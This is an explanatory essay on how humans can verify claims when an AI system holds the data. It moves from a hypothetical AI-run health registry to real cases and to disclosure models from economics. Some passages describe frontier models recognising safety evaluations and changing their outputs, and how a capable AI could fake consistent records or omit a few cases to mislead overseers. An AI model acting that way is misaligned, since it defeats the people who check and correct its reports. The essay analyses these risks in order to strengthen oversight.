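# Information asymmetry between AI systems and humans, and the limits of independent verification

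## What it means to check a claim when someone else holds the data

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party knows something relevant that the other does not. Economists have studied it closely since the 1970s, starting with markets such as used cars, where the seller knows the car's faults and the buyer has to guess. The problem is harder with AI, because an AI system may hold data that nobody else has and may also analyse those data better than the people who depend on the answer. How much can those people still find out for themselves? Here, the "holder" is the party that has the data behind a claim, and the "checker" is the person, institution or machine that tries to find out whether the claim is true.

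Suppose a country keeps the health records of ten million patients in one national registry run by an AI system. The system receives every prescription, test result, hospital stay and death, and no ministry, hospital or university has a full copy of the data. Half a million of the patients take a new blood-pressure drug. The system reports that the drug is safe, meaning that people who take it die or fall seriously ill no more often than similar people who don't. The health ministry wants to know whether this is true before doctors prescribe the drug to anyone else.

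### Three gaps: data, skill and cost

The ministry could be stuck for quite different reasons, and it matters which.

A data gap exists when only the system sees the records. The ministry's statisticians could analyze the files if they had them, so the remedy is access. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a real example. Its developer keeps the workings a trade secret. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that COMPAS is a simple statistical model, only marginally better at predicting reoffending than untrained volunteers, and that any trained reviewer could assess it if the developer disclosed how it works. Forced disclosure would solve most of the problem.

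Checking a claim about a system requires access to the system itself, because a description of its method leaves a lot out. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of FST, a program that courts have relied on to interpret DNA evidence. The auditors read the source code and found that the program dropped some weakly informative stretches of DNA. Later work showed that this overstated the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned of the omission from the documentation, and the auditors had the code only because a federal court had ordered its release.

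Now suppose the ministry gets all ten million records along with the system's full analysis, and nobody on the staff can follow it. The staff lack the skill to check the analysis, so more disclosure would not help. The ministry could hire an expert who understands it, but would then have to trust the expert. Or it could look for a procedure that lets a weaker checker test a conclusion without redoing the reasoning behind it. Such procedures exist for some claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a paper on having AI systems argue in front of a human overseer, grants that a suitable protocol may let her check a computation she could never reproduce. It also warns that even when she reaches the correct verdict, the protocol does not necessarily control what else the AI systems tell her, so they may still steer how she interprets the evidence.

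The last possibility, which is very common, is that the checker lacks the staff or time. The ministry has the records and its doctors understand them, but reading one file takes five minutes. Ten million files would take about 830,000 hours, or roughly 460 people working for a year, and the decision is due next month. The ministry needs more reviewers, more time, or a smaller task, such as checking a random sample. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem. By early 2025 it had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Rost notes that its reviewers can assess any one of them, but the whole portfolio strains the agency. Sorting the devices by risk helps, but the lowest-risk ones stay unreviewed.

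Even with very generous access, checking a claim can take an outsider more work than it takes the company that holds the data. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the newspaper's side could search the training data. According to Cen and colleagues, the Times had put in over 150 hours when a deletion wiped out the programs and search results on one of the machines. The two sides disagree about whose fault it was.

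The same authors list seven things that AI companies tend to have and their opponents in court tend to lack. Models, data, documentation and logs fall under the data gap, expertise under the skill gap, and computing power and infrastructure under the cost gap. The fit is loose, partly because, they argue, one kind of access can often substitute for another. Someone who can't look inside a model may learn much the same by asking it enough questions, given enough computing power and the logs of what users asked. So a checker who is short of data can sometimes make up for it with more work. But if a patient's death appears only in a record that the registry never releases, no analysis of the other records can recover it.

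### Discovery and verification

The registry might make both discovery and verification harder. Discovery means reaching a conclusion that nobody suspected, and verification means finding out whether it is true.

Losing access to the data makes problems much harder to discover. Suppose the drug destroys the liver of one user in 50,000. The registry, with half a million users, should contain about ten such cases, while a clinic with 500 users has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing even one. But people without the data can still come to suspect the drug. A chemist might notice that the molecule resembles an older drug with a bad history, a nurse might see two odd cases in a month and start asking around, or somebody might just guess. The suspicion does not have to be right at this stage.

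Verifying a claim is harder than suspecting it, because verification requires evidence about that particular claim. In the registry case, the best evidence is held in one place, so whoever controls the records can block the test entirely, even though they can't stop people from being suspicious.

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of COVID-19 patients that linked hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, to a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization then temporarily halted its own trials of the drug. The study's data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder was a co-author. Critics questioned the data almost at once, according to *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. More than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter asking for independent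 validation.

Outsiders raised doubts within about a week without the database, but the independent reviewers whom the other three authors commissioned to check the study wanted the full dataset on their own servers. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) reports that Surgisphere refused, citing client agreements and confidentiality, and that the reviewers withdrew. The three authors then retracted the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". A second paper based on Surgisphere's data, in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, was also retracted. The American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020) quotes a letter in which the second paper's authors concede that not all of them had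 access to the raw data.

The failed audit showed only that nobody outside the company could tell whether the records were false. By itself, it did not show that they were, or that hydroxychloroquine was harmless. That uncertainty is enough for a journal, which can withdraw a paper and leave the question open, but the ministry still has to advise doctors.

### Three tests of independence

If the ministry does get its check, the check's value depends on whether the data holder could have determined the result. From here on, "independent verification" means a check whose result the holder could not have determined, because the data, the method and the checker are all outside its control. This gives three tests: who supplies the data, who chooses the question and the method, and who does the checking.

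A check can easily pass two of these tests, fail the third, and still produce a respectable-looking report. Suppose the ministry hires professors from abroad, and the registry system sends them an extract of 50,000 records. The professors are honest and use whatever methods they like, but the system picked the records and could have left out the patients who died. In a second case, the professors receive every record but may look only at the first thirty days of treatment, and the damage takes a year to appear. In a third, the ministry collects records directly from the hospitals and writes its own question, but gives the analysis to a second copy of the same AI system.

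American courts have struggled with who should do the checking. TrueAllele is another program for analysing DNA evidence. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to give a defendant its source code, reasoning that expert testimony and peer-reviewed validation studies were enough to assess its reliability. Most of that evidence came from its developer, Dr. Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution. In 2021 a New Jersey court found that Perlin had written six of the program's seven validation studies and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The court ordered access to the code, which was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them.

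None of this shows that TrueAllele analyzes DNA incorrectly. Perlin's studies passed peer review and may well be correct. The New Jersey court was troubled by the circular use of the developer's own studies as the reason for refusing the access that anyone would need to rebut them. Cen and colleagues call the general pattern the "privatization of proof", in which the holder can demand a justification for access even though that justification is in the files being withheld.

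The choice of question gets too little attention. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on AI accountability, distinguishes information that companies push out, such as reports on their models, from information that outsiders pull out through access to the systems. The agency recommends a mix of the two, but by the tests here they are far from equal, because a company that publishes a report has also decided what to measure. Outsiders with access can at least choose the question, even if the answer still comes from the company's machines.

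In practice, the party holding the data often controls only part of a check. In the New York Times case, the court seems to have settled on finding the newspaper's articles in the training data by matching web addresses and runs of six words, so OpenAI did not choose the method alone. But OpenAI holds the data and can run the search, and six-word matching will miss paraphrased articles. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, treats access to information and the independence of auditors as separate requirements, which seems right. It also considers alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

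An evaluator can also fail the test about data in a subtler way, because when it questions an AI model, the model's answers are the data. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80% and adjusted their outputs accordingly. In that situation, even an evaluator who wrote the questions and ran the test is relying on evidence that the model influenced. Rost thinks disclosure cannot solve this, since even full access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) may not reveal how it will behave when nobody is testing it. His wider hypothesis, that opacity changes in kind as systems surpass their overseers, is based on six cases that he rated alone.

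An independent check rules out one explanation for a reassuring result, which is that the data holder arranged it. The check can still be poor, because outside statisticians can make mistakes.

### The system and the company that runs it

So far it has made no difference whether the holder is the AI system or the company behind it. Often it does.

If the company can open and read the registry, then for the ministry's purposes the company holds the data, and a court can order it to preserve evidence. By June 2025 a court had ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs even where users had deleted their chats, and OpenAI appealed. Such an order doesn't help if the company doesn't know the answer either. The company may run the system and own the servers, yet have no better idea than the ministry why the analysis came out as it did. It then has to check the analysis just as the ministry does. NTIA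 describes a milder version of this problem along the commercial chain, in which firms that deploy AI systems lack information that the developers have, the public lacks information that both have, and the developers may not know how people use their products.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, mathematically models the case where the AI system itself holds the data. An AI agent proposes an action and privately knows how good it is, while the human supervisor privately knows what she wants. She can trust the agent or step in to oversee it. Tong compares the best joint policy with a short-sighted rule that people might naturally follow, and finds a range of situations in which the short-sighted rule allows harm that the best policy would avoid. In these situations, the agent knows that the action is harmful and that a shutdown would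 help, but the supervisor relies on her prior beliefs and chooses not to oversee it. The agent and supervisor share a goal in this model, so the harm can occur without any deceit by the agent. The result comes from a stylised game, and how wide this range is in practice is unknown.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

Even access to every record might not give people all the information an AI system has. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, imagines a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what she does say. To predict well, the model may form a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but the trainers have nothing to check that picture against. Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it directly, using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable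 answers also gives this one. (A model that learns to forecast tomorrow might also forecast next month, though he considers this sort of transfer dicey.) Everything else is inaccessible. The line is blurry, since some things are merely harder to check than others, and some questions about Alice's thoughts may have no single right answer. He also contrasts whether a person is coughing with what is happening in her immune system, and a similar contrast applies to the registry. The ministry can count coughs. If the registry system has worked out what the drug does inside the body, that information may not be in any record the ministry could demand, and whether researchers can extract it from the system's internals is still an open problem.

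### When one system dominates

In the cases above, the ministry had its own means of reasoning about the evidence. It lacks even that when an AI system is dominant, meaning that the system holds most of the evidence on a matter and is also the main tool people use to reason about it. The registry system becomes dominant if the ministry's statisticians use it to write their code, the professors from abroad use it to summarise the records, and the journals use it to review the resulting paper. The statisticians, professors and journals could all be formally independent, but the same system would have shaped each step.

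Even the choice of measure is then in doubt. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the companion paper to Rost's, considers AI whose abilities far exceed those of its overseers, and argues that such a system may be the only party able to judge whether a measure captures what people care about. For instance, hospital admissions may be a fair measure of harm from the drug, or the harm may mostly be fatigue and confusion that don't send people to hospital. If only the registry system understands the drug well enough to say which, the ministry is relying on it both to set the standard and to judge whether it has met that standard. The paper addresses an extreme case, and dominance comes in degrees. A registry is some distance from that extreme if its hospitals keep their own files and the country's universities use other software.

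## What people can work out from public evidence alone

People can sometimes discover a hidden fact even when someone else holds all the data about it. They need a public trace, which is evidence of the fact that they can observe without the data holder's cooperation. For example, the health ministry might compare the registry system's report with the number of liver transplants in the country, or ask pharmacists whether patients keep coming back ill.

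Outsiders have worked from public evidence alone, using old journals, newspaper tables and the printed totals of a research paper. Some reached the right answer within hours, but getting it confirmed took between two weeks and eight and a half years.

### The missing papers on nuclear fission

In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. When he got hold of some recent foreign journals, he saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume Soviet research and build a bomb. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's short biographical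 note, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The public learned of the Western project in August 1945, about three years after his letter.

Secrecy explained the gap in the journals much better than a wartime shortage of physicists did. Physicists might have joined the army or moved to radar, but a general shortage should have reduced publication in every subject. Only fission had vanished, and it had been one of the most exciting topics in physics just before the war. A reader without Flyorov's background would probably not have noticed that anything was missing.

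Moscow already knew of the British and American bomb efforts before Flyorov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, date the first Soviet intelligence reports on them to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Spies with inside information and a physicist with a few journals reached the same conclusion independently. Flyorov could not learn from the journals how far the work had got, and if the Western governments had expected such a reader, they could have kept printing harmless papers on fission to mislead him.

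### Madoff's impossible returns

Bernard Madoff ran a New York investment business that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid existing investors with money from new ones. In late 1999 a rival firm in Boston asked one of its derivatives specialists, Harry Markopolos, to copy Madoff's strategy. Markopolos had a one-page marketing document that described the strategy and listed the monthly returns from January 1993 to March 2000. By his own account, he suspected fraud within five minutes.

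Madoff said he bought 30 to 35 large stocks that together tracked the S&P 100, an index of big American companies. He also said he sold call options, which gave up some of his gains if the index rose, and bought put options, which would pay out if it fell. A portfolio like this has smaller ups and downs than the market but still moves with it to some degree. Markopolos (2009) says in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* that he would have expected a correlation of about 50% with the wider S&P 500 and wouldn't have questioned anything from 30% to 60%. Madoff's was 6%. Madoff reported three losing months out of 87, while the market had more than two dozen. In August 1998, the S&P 500 fell by 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%.

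Markopolos then looked up the options in the *Wall Street Journal*. His notes, preserved in the *Requested Files* (2001) of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, give the figures for 2 May 2000. There were 102,745 call contracts on the index in existence. Each covered 100 units of an index that stood at 776.75, so together they covered about $8 billion of stock. Madoff's strategy required him to sell calls covering as much stock as he held, and Markopolos thought Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion. He would have needed between 38% and 88% of all the calls, and nobody in the market had noticed a trader of that size.

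This is strong evidence, though a little weaker than Markopolos later suggested. In the transcript of the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), he claims that Madoff was several times the size of the whole market for these options. That may be true of later years, when the fund was much bigger, but his figures for 2000 don't show it. Madoff might also have bought options privately from banks, and the newspaper would not have listed those. Employees of another firm considered this possibility in emails that the SEC found in 2004, but could not imagine who would have taken the other side of such large trades.

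Markopolos was more careful in 2001, when he told the SEC that he had no hard evidence of fraud and that Madoff might really be earning the returns, just not in the way Madoff described. He asked the agency to visit Madoff. He also had more than public documents, because his colleagues interviewed staff at the funds that sent Madoff their clients' money.

He first took his analysis to the SEC in May 2000. Madoff confessed in December 2008, after the financial crisis had left him without enough cash to pay investors who wanted to withdraw. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009), the agency's inspector general, counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, two investigations and three examinations. The staff never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party. In 1992 they wanted the clearing house's records of who owned which shares, but they took Madoff's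 copy instead of asking the clearing house. In a later investigation they asked the brokers' self-regulatory body whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, and did not inquire further when it said he had none.

Several private firms that could not compel Madoff to show them anything saw the same warning signs and decided that investing with him was unwise. The SEC had that power and a list of about 30 red flags. One of its examiners dismissed the list in an email on the grounds that the list's author lacked the staff's detailed understanding of Madoff's operations (Lamore, Nee and colleagues, 2005, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*). Madoff later cited the SEC's examinations to reassure hesitant investors.

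Anyone who understood Madoff's public figures could see which records to request and from whom. The figures alone did not prove what he was doing, but one completed request would probably have been enough to prove it.

### Too many deaths in Australia

Surgisphere never released the patient records behind its study, but the paper in *The Lancet* gave totals by continent for 96,032 patients, as the *Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel* points out. Anybody could compare those totals with official counts, and James Watson, a statistician at a tropical medicine unit in Bangkok, did so with his colleagues.

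CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows* describes objections to some very odd numbers. Five Australian hospitals had apparently recorded more deaths than the whole country had during the study period. In Africa, hospitals linked to Surgisphere would have treated a quarter of the continent's known COVID-19 patients and seen 40% of its deaths from the disease. Watson also noticed that the share of patients receiving antiviral drugs was between 38% and 41% on every continent, although treatment varied widely around the world.

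In *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, an interview published by the Menzies School of Health Research, Watson recalls that he then contacted Joshua Davis, who headed the Australasian Society for Infectious Diseases. Davis asked the big Australian hospitals about Surgisphere. None had heard of the company or given it any data.

*The Lancet* first published a correction. Surgisphere said it had filed an Asian hospital under Australia, and reclassifying it made the Australian death count possible again. Nobody outside the company could check whether the hospital existed. Whoever holds the data can often resolve a contradiction by adding a detail that only they can see. But the correction did not address the African data, and the company's second paper had similar problems. According to MORU, where Watson worked, the paper claimed more COVID-19 patients in Surgisphere's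 UK hospitals than were in hospital in the whole of the UK, and the same was true of Turkey.

*The Lancet* published the study on 22 May 2020, the critics sent their open letter on 28 May, and both journals retracted on 4 June. This took 13 days from publication, compared with eight and a half years for Madoff. Publicity alone doesn't explain the difference, since two publications had questioned Madoff's returns in 2001. It probably helped that the journals could retract a paper without first establishing fraud, and that the study's other authors had reputations to protect.

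### Averages that cannot exist

Some checks need no outside figures. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who look for errors in published research, described a simple one in *The GRIM Test* (2017). GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

Suppose 28 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their average as 5.19. The 28 ratings must add up to a whole number. Rounded to two decimal places, a sum of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a sum of 146 gives 5.21, so the average cannot be 5.19.

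The test works best on small groups. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal numbers from 5.00 to 5.99 are possible averages, so an average made up at random would fail about 72% of the time. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal number is possible, and the test can't detect a made-up average. The same happens if 28 people each answer four questions and the researchers average all 112 answers.

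An impossible average can come from an honest mistake rather than fraud. If one person skipped the question and the other 27 answers added up to 140, the average would be 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. The paper would then have the right average but the wrong number of people. The arithmetic shows only that the reported average, the number of answers and the use of whole-number ratings can't all be right. A reader can't tell from the paper which of the three is wrong.

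Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and found 71 that they could test. In 36 of these, at least one average was impossible, and 16 had more than one. They requested the data for 21 articles and received it for nine. The data showed at least one reporting error in each of the nine. This is a good record for a test that takes a minute with a calculator, although the articles whose data were shared may not be typical. Readers of the other 12 know that something in the article is wrong but may never find out what.

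### How much a trace should count

The ministry needs a way to decide how seriously to take a clue. Suppose it first estimates a 1% chance that the blood-pressure drug seriously damages the liver. Nurses at three hospitals then report a cluster of liver failures among patients who take it. Judging from earlier drugs, the ministry estimates that such a cluster turns up for 40% of harmful drugs and, by coincidence, for 2% of safe ones. The cluster is therefore 20 times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it is safe, and this number is called the likelihood ratio.

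Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99, and 20 out of 119 is about 17%. Counts of drugs give about the same result. Out of 1,000 such drugs, 10 are harmful and 4 of those produce a cluster, while 990 are safe and about 20 of those produce one too. So about 24 drugs produce a cluster, and 4 of them are harmful.

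A 17% chance that the drug is dangerous means it is probably safe, so the ministry should not announce that it destroys livers. But half a million people are taking it, and opening the records is a small burden by comparison, so the ministry has good reason to demand them. Markopolos was in a similar position in 2001, when he asked the SEC for a visit rather than an arrest.

The answer is only as accurate as the estimates. With a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability is just under 5%, and with 100 it is about 50%. A second clue of the same strength would raise 17% to about 80% if it were independent of the first, but it would add almost nothing if it came from the same nurses talking to a newspaper.

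Hearing nothing is much weaker evidence than hearing of a cluster. The ministry estimates that 60% of harmful drugs and 98% of safe ones produce no cluster. So if no nurse reports a cluster, the chance that the drug is harmful falls only from 1% to about 0.6%.

### When two worlds look the same

Sometimes there is no trace to weigh. Let A be the world in which the drug is safe and B the world in which it is harmful, and let E be all the evidence that the public can see. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E in world B divided by its probability in world A:

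P(E | B) / P(E | A)

If both worlds would produce exactly the same public evidence, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The two worlds are then observationally equivalent, and even a much more intelligent analyst couldn't tell from E alone which one they live in. People may still have good reasons to think that B is unlikely, but they had those reasons before they looked at E.

In practice the worlds often differ slightly, but the difference hardly helps. Suppose the country publishes its yearly total of liver failures, normally about 400, and the drug harms one in 50,000 users, which adds ten cases. The public would see a total of about 410, but the total varies by 20 or so from year to year by chance. If the cases are independent, a total of 410 is only about 1.13 times as likely with a harmful drug as with a harmless one, so the ministry's 1% becomes 1.1%.

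Markopolos met this problem with Madoff. Besides a Ponzi scheme, he considered front-running, in which a broker illegally trades ahead of his own customers' orders. Madoff also owned a large brokerage, so he could have earned real profits that way and used the options story as a cover. Markopolos admits that in 2000 and 2001 his team had too little information to tell which it was. Later the team worked out how much money Madoff was managing, and the totals kept growing. Front-running on that scale would have been impossible to hide from the brokerage's customers. By November 2005, Markopolos thought there was only a slight chance that Madoff was front-running.

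Two possible worlds that are indistinguishable on today's evidence can become distinguishable once somebody collects more. People can also misjudge whether the evidence already available distinguishes them. To many of Madoff's investors, his returns looked like those of an unusually good trader. Newspapers printed options tables that were evidence against this, but few of the investors would have known how to use them.

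### Why a consistent report can still be false

Consistency checks can refute a report but can't confirm it. If a report contradicts itself or a reliable public record, something in it must be wrong. A report that contradicts neither could still be a carefully prepared falsehood.

Passing a check is some evidence against careless fabrication. A made-up average for 28 people has a 28% chance of passing the GRIM test by luck, and the chance that ten such averages, made up separately, all pass is about three in a million. So when a paper with ten such averages passes, readers can be fairly sure that nobody simply typed in numbers that looked right.

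But the test is easy to get around. Anyone who invents a full set of answers for the 28 people and calculates the averages from them will pass every time, so GRIM cannot distinguish a careful fraud from an honest researcher. To tell them apart, readers need evidence from outside the paper, such as the fact that a hospital which should have supplied the patients has never heard of the company.

More checks of the same kind don't solve this, because invented records will pass even a thousand internal checks if whoever made them up did the arithmetic properly. Spending ten minutes on the phone to a few hospitals might be more useful.

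### What changes when the holder is an AI system

These cases probably make outsiders look better at detecting deception than they are, because the list can't include deceptions that nobody noticed. Even the Madoff case is a doubtful success for them, since he stayed in business until he ran out of money.

Some of the holders also made elementary mistakes. Madoff compared his returns with the S&P 500 when his strategy was supposed to follow the S&P 100, and his performance chart was almost a straight line. Markopolos concedes that Madoff would have passed the first five-minute check if he had claimed to own all 100 stocks in the index. A capable AI system that was trying to mislead people would be unlikely to make such mistakes. It could check its report against every official statistic before releasing it, and generate ten million fictitious patients and calculate all its figures from them.

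Even a very capable AI system would have trouble keeping a false report on a drug's safety consistent with future evidence, because it can't know in advance what hospitals, insurers and coroners will publish next year. A lie with many visible consequences is therefore hard to keep up. If a drug with half a million users killed one in a hundred of them, 5,000 families would be asking questions. Ten liver failures among the same number of users would be far easier to hide, and the system might only need to leave out ten records, without inventing anything.

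The Surgisphere study was discredited by comparing its figures with Australia's official death counts, which came from health authorities independent of the company. That kind of comparison might not be possible in the registry's country, where every death is reported to the system and the official count may come from the system too. If it does, anyone comparing the two would be checking the report against itself. Undertakers and life insurers would still have their own lists, and the ministry would do better to start with those.

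There is some recent evidence that AI also helps outsiders check published work. In *From E-Waste to Living Space* (2024), Liu, Brandsma and Schreder reported that black plastic kitchen utensils could expose people to a flame retardant at close to the official safety limit. They calculated the daily limit for a 60-kilogram adult by multiplying 60 by 7,000 nanograms, but wrote 42,000 instead of 420,000. The estimated exposure of 34,700 nanograms a day was therefore less than a tenth of the limit. A chemist noticed the mistake, and others soon showed that an AI model could find it when asked to check the paper's mathematics.

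The episode inspired the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to check papers with AI. Elizabeth Gibney's *AI Tools Are Spotting Errors in Research Papers* (*Nature*, March 2025) describes it and a second project, YesNoError. YesNoError had analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months, whereas Brown and Heathers had checked 71. But Brown looked at 40 of the papers that YesNoError had flagged and found 14 false alarms, and many of the remaining complaints were about the writing.

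Later tools seem to be more accurate. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in the formulas, calculations, figures and tables of published AI research. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor. Son and colleagues got much worse results a few months earlier in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025). They gave AI models 83 papers containing 91 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the known errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported were among the 91.

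The two accuracy percentages are not directly comparable. Son and colleagues counted a report as correct only if it matched an error they already knew about, so a real but unlisted mistake would count as a false alarm. The experts in the other study could accept any real mistake. The models in both studies are also more than a year old. The low share of serious errors found is more worrying than either accuracy percentage, because a checker that accurately reports mostly small mistakes could still miss a serious one.

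Nearly all of these errors were honest mistakes. The dropped zero in the kitchen study, for example, was not meant to escape an AI checker. Finding what a careless author overlooked is easier than finding what a capable system has deliberately hidden, so success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second.

Tools like these benefit the ministry mostly by lowering costs and to some extent by adding skill. If the tools don't run on the registry system itself, a small team could use them to search every published coroner's report, insurance filing and hospital bulletin in the country within days. The team might well find a pattern that no nurse had noticed, but not one that appears only in the registry's own records.

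## What a holder of evidence has reason to reveal

If a pattern appears only in the registry's records, the ministry hears of it only if the company that runs the registry reports it. The ministry can still learn something from the report, and even from a missing report, if it knows what the company wants it to believe. For example, if the company earns a small fee on every prescription of the new drug, it has a reason to make the drug look better than it is, and the ministry can allow for that.

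Economists have several models of this situation. In each one, they look for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. Frechette (2017) sorts the main models by whether the receiver can verify the informed party's messages and whether that party commits in advance to what it will reveal. What the informed party has reason to reveal differs greatly between models.

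### Statements that nobody can check

The worst case for the ministry is that the company can say anything and nobody can check it. Economists call this cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of it.

Say the ministry must decide what share of eligible patients should get the drug. The right share, t, depends on facts in the registry. Before it hears anything, the ministry thinks t is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the ministry chooses share a, its loss is (a − t)² and the company's loss is (a − t − b)². The company therefore always wants the share to be b higher than t, where b is the company's bias. The ministry knows b but not t.

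Let b be 1/20, or five percentage points. If the ministry believed any exact figure the company gave, the company would add five points. The ministry would expect this and subtract five, the company would then add ten, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

Rough statements can still be credible. If the company can say only "few", "some" or "many", it can exaggerate only by a whole category, which usually overshoots the share it wants. Suppose the right share of patients to treat is 10%, so the company would like 15%. In the equilibrium below, the ministry treats about 7% of patients if the company says "few" and 30% if it says "some". The company truthfully says "few", because 7% is closer to 15%.

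The size of the categories follows from two conditions. The ministry's best response to a category is its midpoint. And at the boundary between two categories, tᵢ, the company must be indifferent between them, so its favourite share has to lie exactly halfway between the two midpoints:

tᵢ + b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each category is 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 1/20, that is 1/5. Three categories of width w, w + 1/5 and w + 2/5 must add up to 1, which makes w equal to 2/15. The cuts therefore fall at 2/15 and 7/15, or about 13% and 47%, and the ministry's three responses are about 7%, 30% and 73%. The top category covers more than half the range, so the company's message is vaguest when the drug is good for many people.

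A fourth category won't fit, because the extra widths alone (1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5) would exceed the whole range. In general, N categories are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. If b is 1/4, even two are impossible, since the upper one would have to be wider than the lower one by the entire range. At that bias or more, the company can convey nothing, and the ministry treats 50% of patients whatever the company says. The words only label the categories, so the company might as well use the names of football teams, as Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides.

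Talk can also fail when the bias is much smaller. If the ministry ignores every message, the company has no reason to choose its messages carefully, and the ministry is then right to ignore them. The model does not determine which equilibrium the two sides will reach.

The ministry would make smaller errors if it let the company set the share itself. With three categories, the ministry's typical error (the root mean square) is about 13 percentage points, while the company's choice would be off only by its bias of five points. If the ministry knew nothing, its typical error would be 29 points, so even handing the decision to a company with a bias of 25 points would be slightly better than guessing. This is an argument for deferring to a well-informed AI system, but it depends entirely on the ministry being right about b. The company can't establish its own bias by talking, for the same reason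 that it can't establish t.

### When silence is bad news

The ministry does much better if the company can withhold evidence but can't forge it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces models of this kind to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose the registry holds a file, signed by the hospitals, that proves the drug's safety score, from 0 to 100. Every score is equally likely at the outset. The company can show the file or withhold it, and wants the ministry to believe the score is as high as possible.

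If the ministry responds to silence by assuming an average drug, with a score of 50, every company with a score above 50 will show its file. Only those below 50 will stay silent, so the ministry should assume a score of 25 when it hears nothing. But then every company above 25 gains by showing its file, and the ministry's guess falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. In the end every company except the very worst discloses, and the ministry takes silence to mean the lowest possible score.

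The result is remarkable because the ministry learns everything from a biased source without any legal power to demand the file. But it depends on many assumptions. The ministry must know that the company has the file and which way the company is biased. Showing the file must cost nothing. The file must be complete, or the company could show an accurate file that covers only selected patients. The ministry must also draw the inference from the company's silence, and people often underestimate how much another party's silence depends on what it knows.

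### When the holder may really not know

Ronald Dye changed one of these assumptions in 1985 by allowing that the company might have no evidence to show. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives a general formula for what a decision maker should believe when someone who may or may not have evidence stays silent.

Let the score run from 0 to 1, and suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has a file. It can't prove that it doesn't have one. If it has one, it withholds any score below some cut-off x. Silence then comes either from companies with no file, whose drugs have an average score of 1/2, or from companies hiding a score between 0 and x, with an average of x/2. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

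belief after silence = (½ · ½ + ½x · x/2) / (½ + ½x)

A company whose score is exactly x is indifferent between showing it and hiding it, so this belief must equal x. That gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Out of 1,000 such companies, 500 have no file, about 207 have one and hide it, and about 293 disclose. The ministry hears nothing from about 707 companies, and 29% of those are hiding a bad result. Because the ministry can't tell which ones, companies with bad results can safely stay silent alongside those with no file, and the unraveling stops.

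The ministry does better as the company becomes more likely to have a file, but only slowly. If that chance rises to 90%, the cut-off falls to about 0.24. At 99% it is still 0.09, so a company with a very dangerous drug can stay silent and look like one of the 1% that have no file.

The registry can hardly deny having the death records. It could say that nobody asked the system to compare liver failures between users and non-users of the drug, and that may well be true. The ministry would gain from a log, outside the company's control, of every analysis the system has run. The log would remove the excuse of ignorance and restart the unravelling, even without revealing any results.

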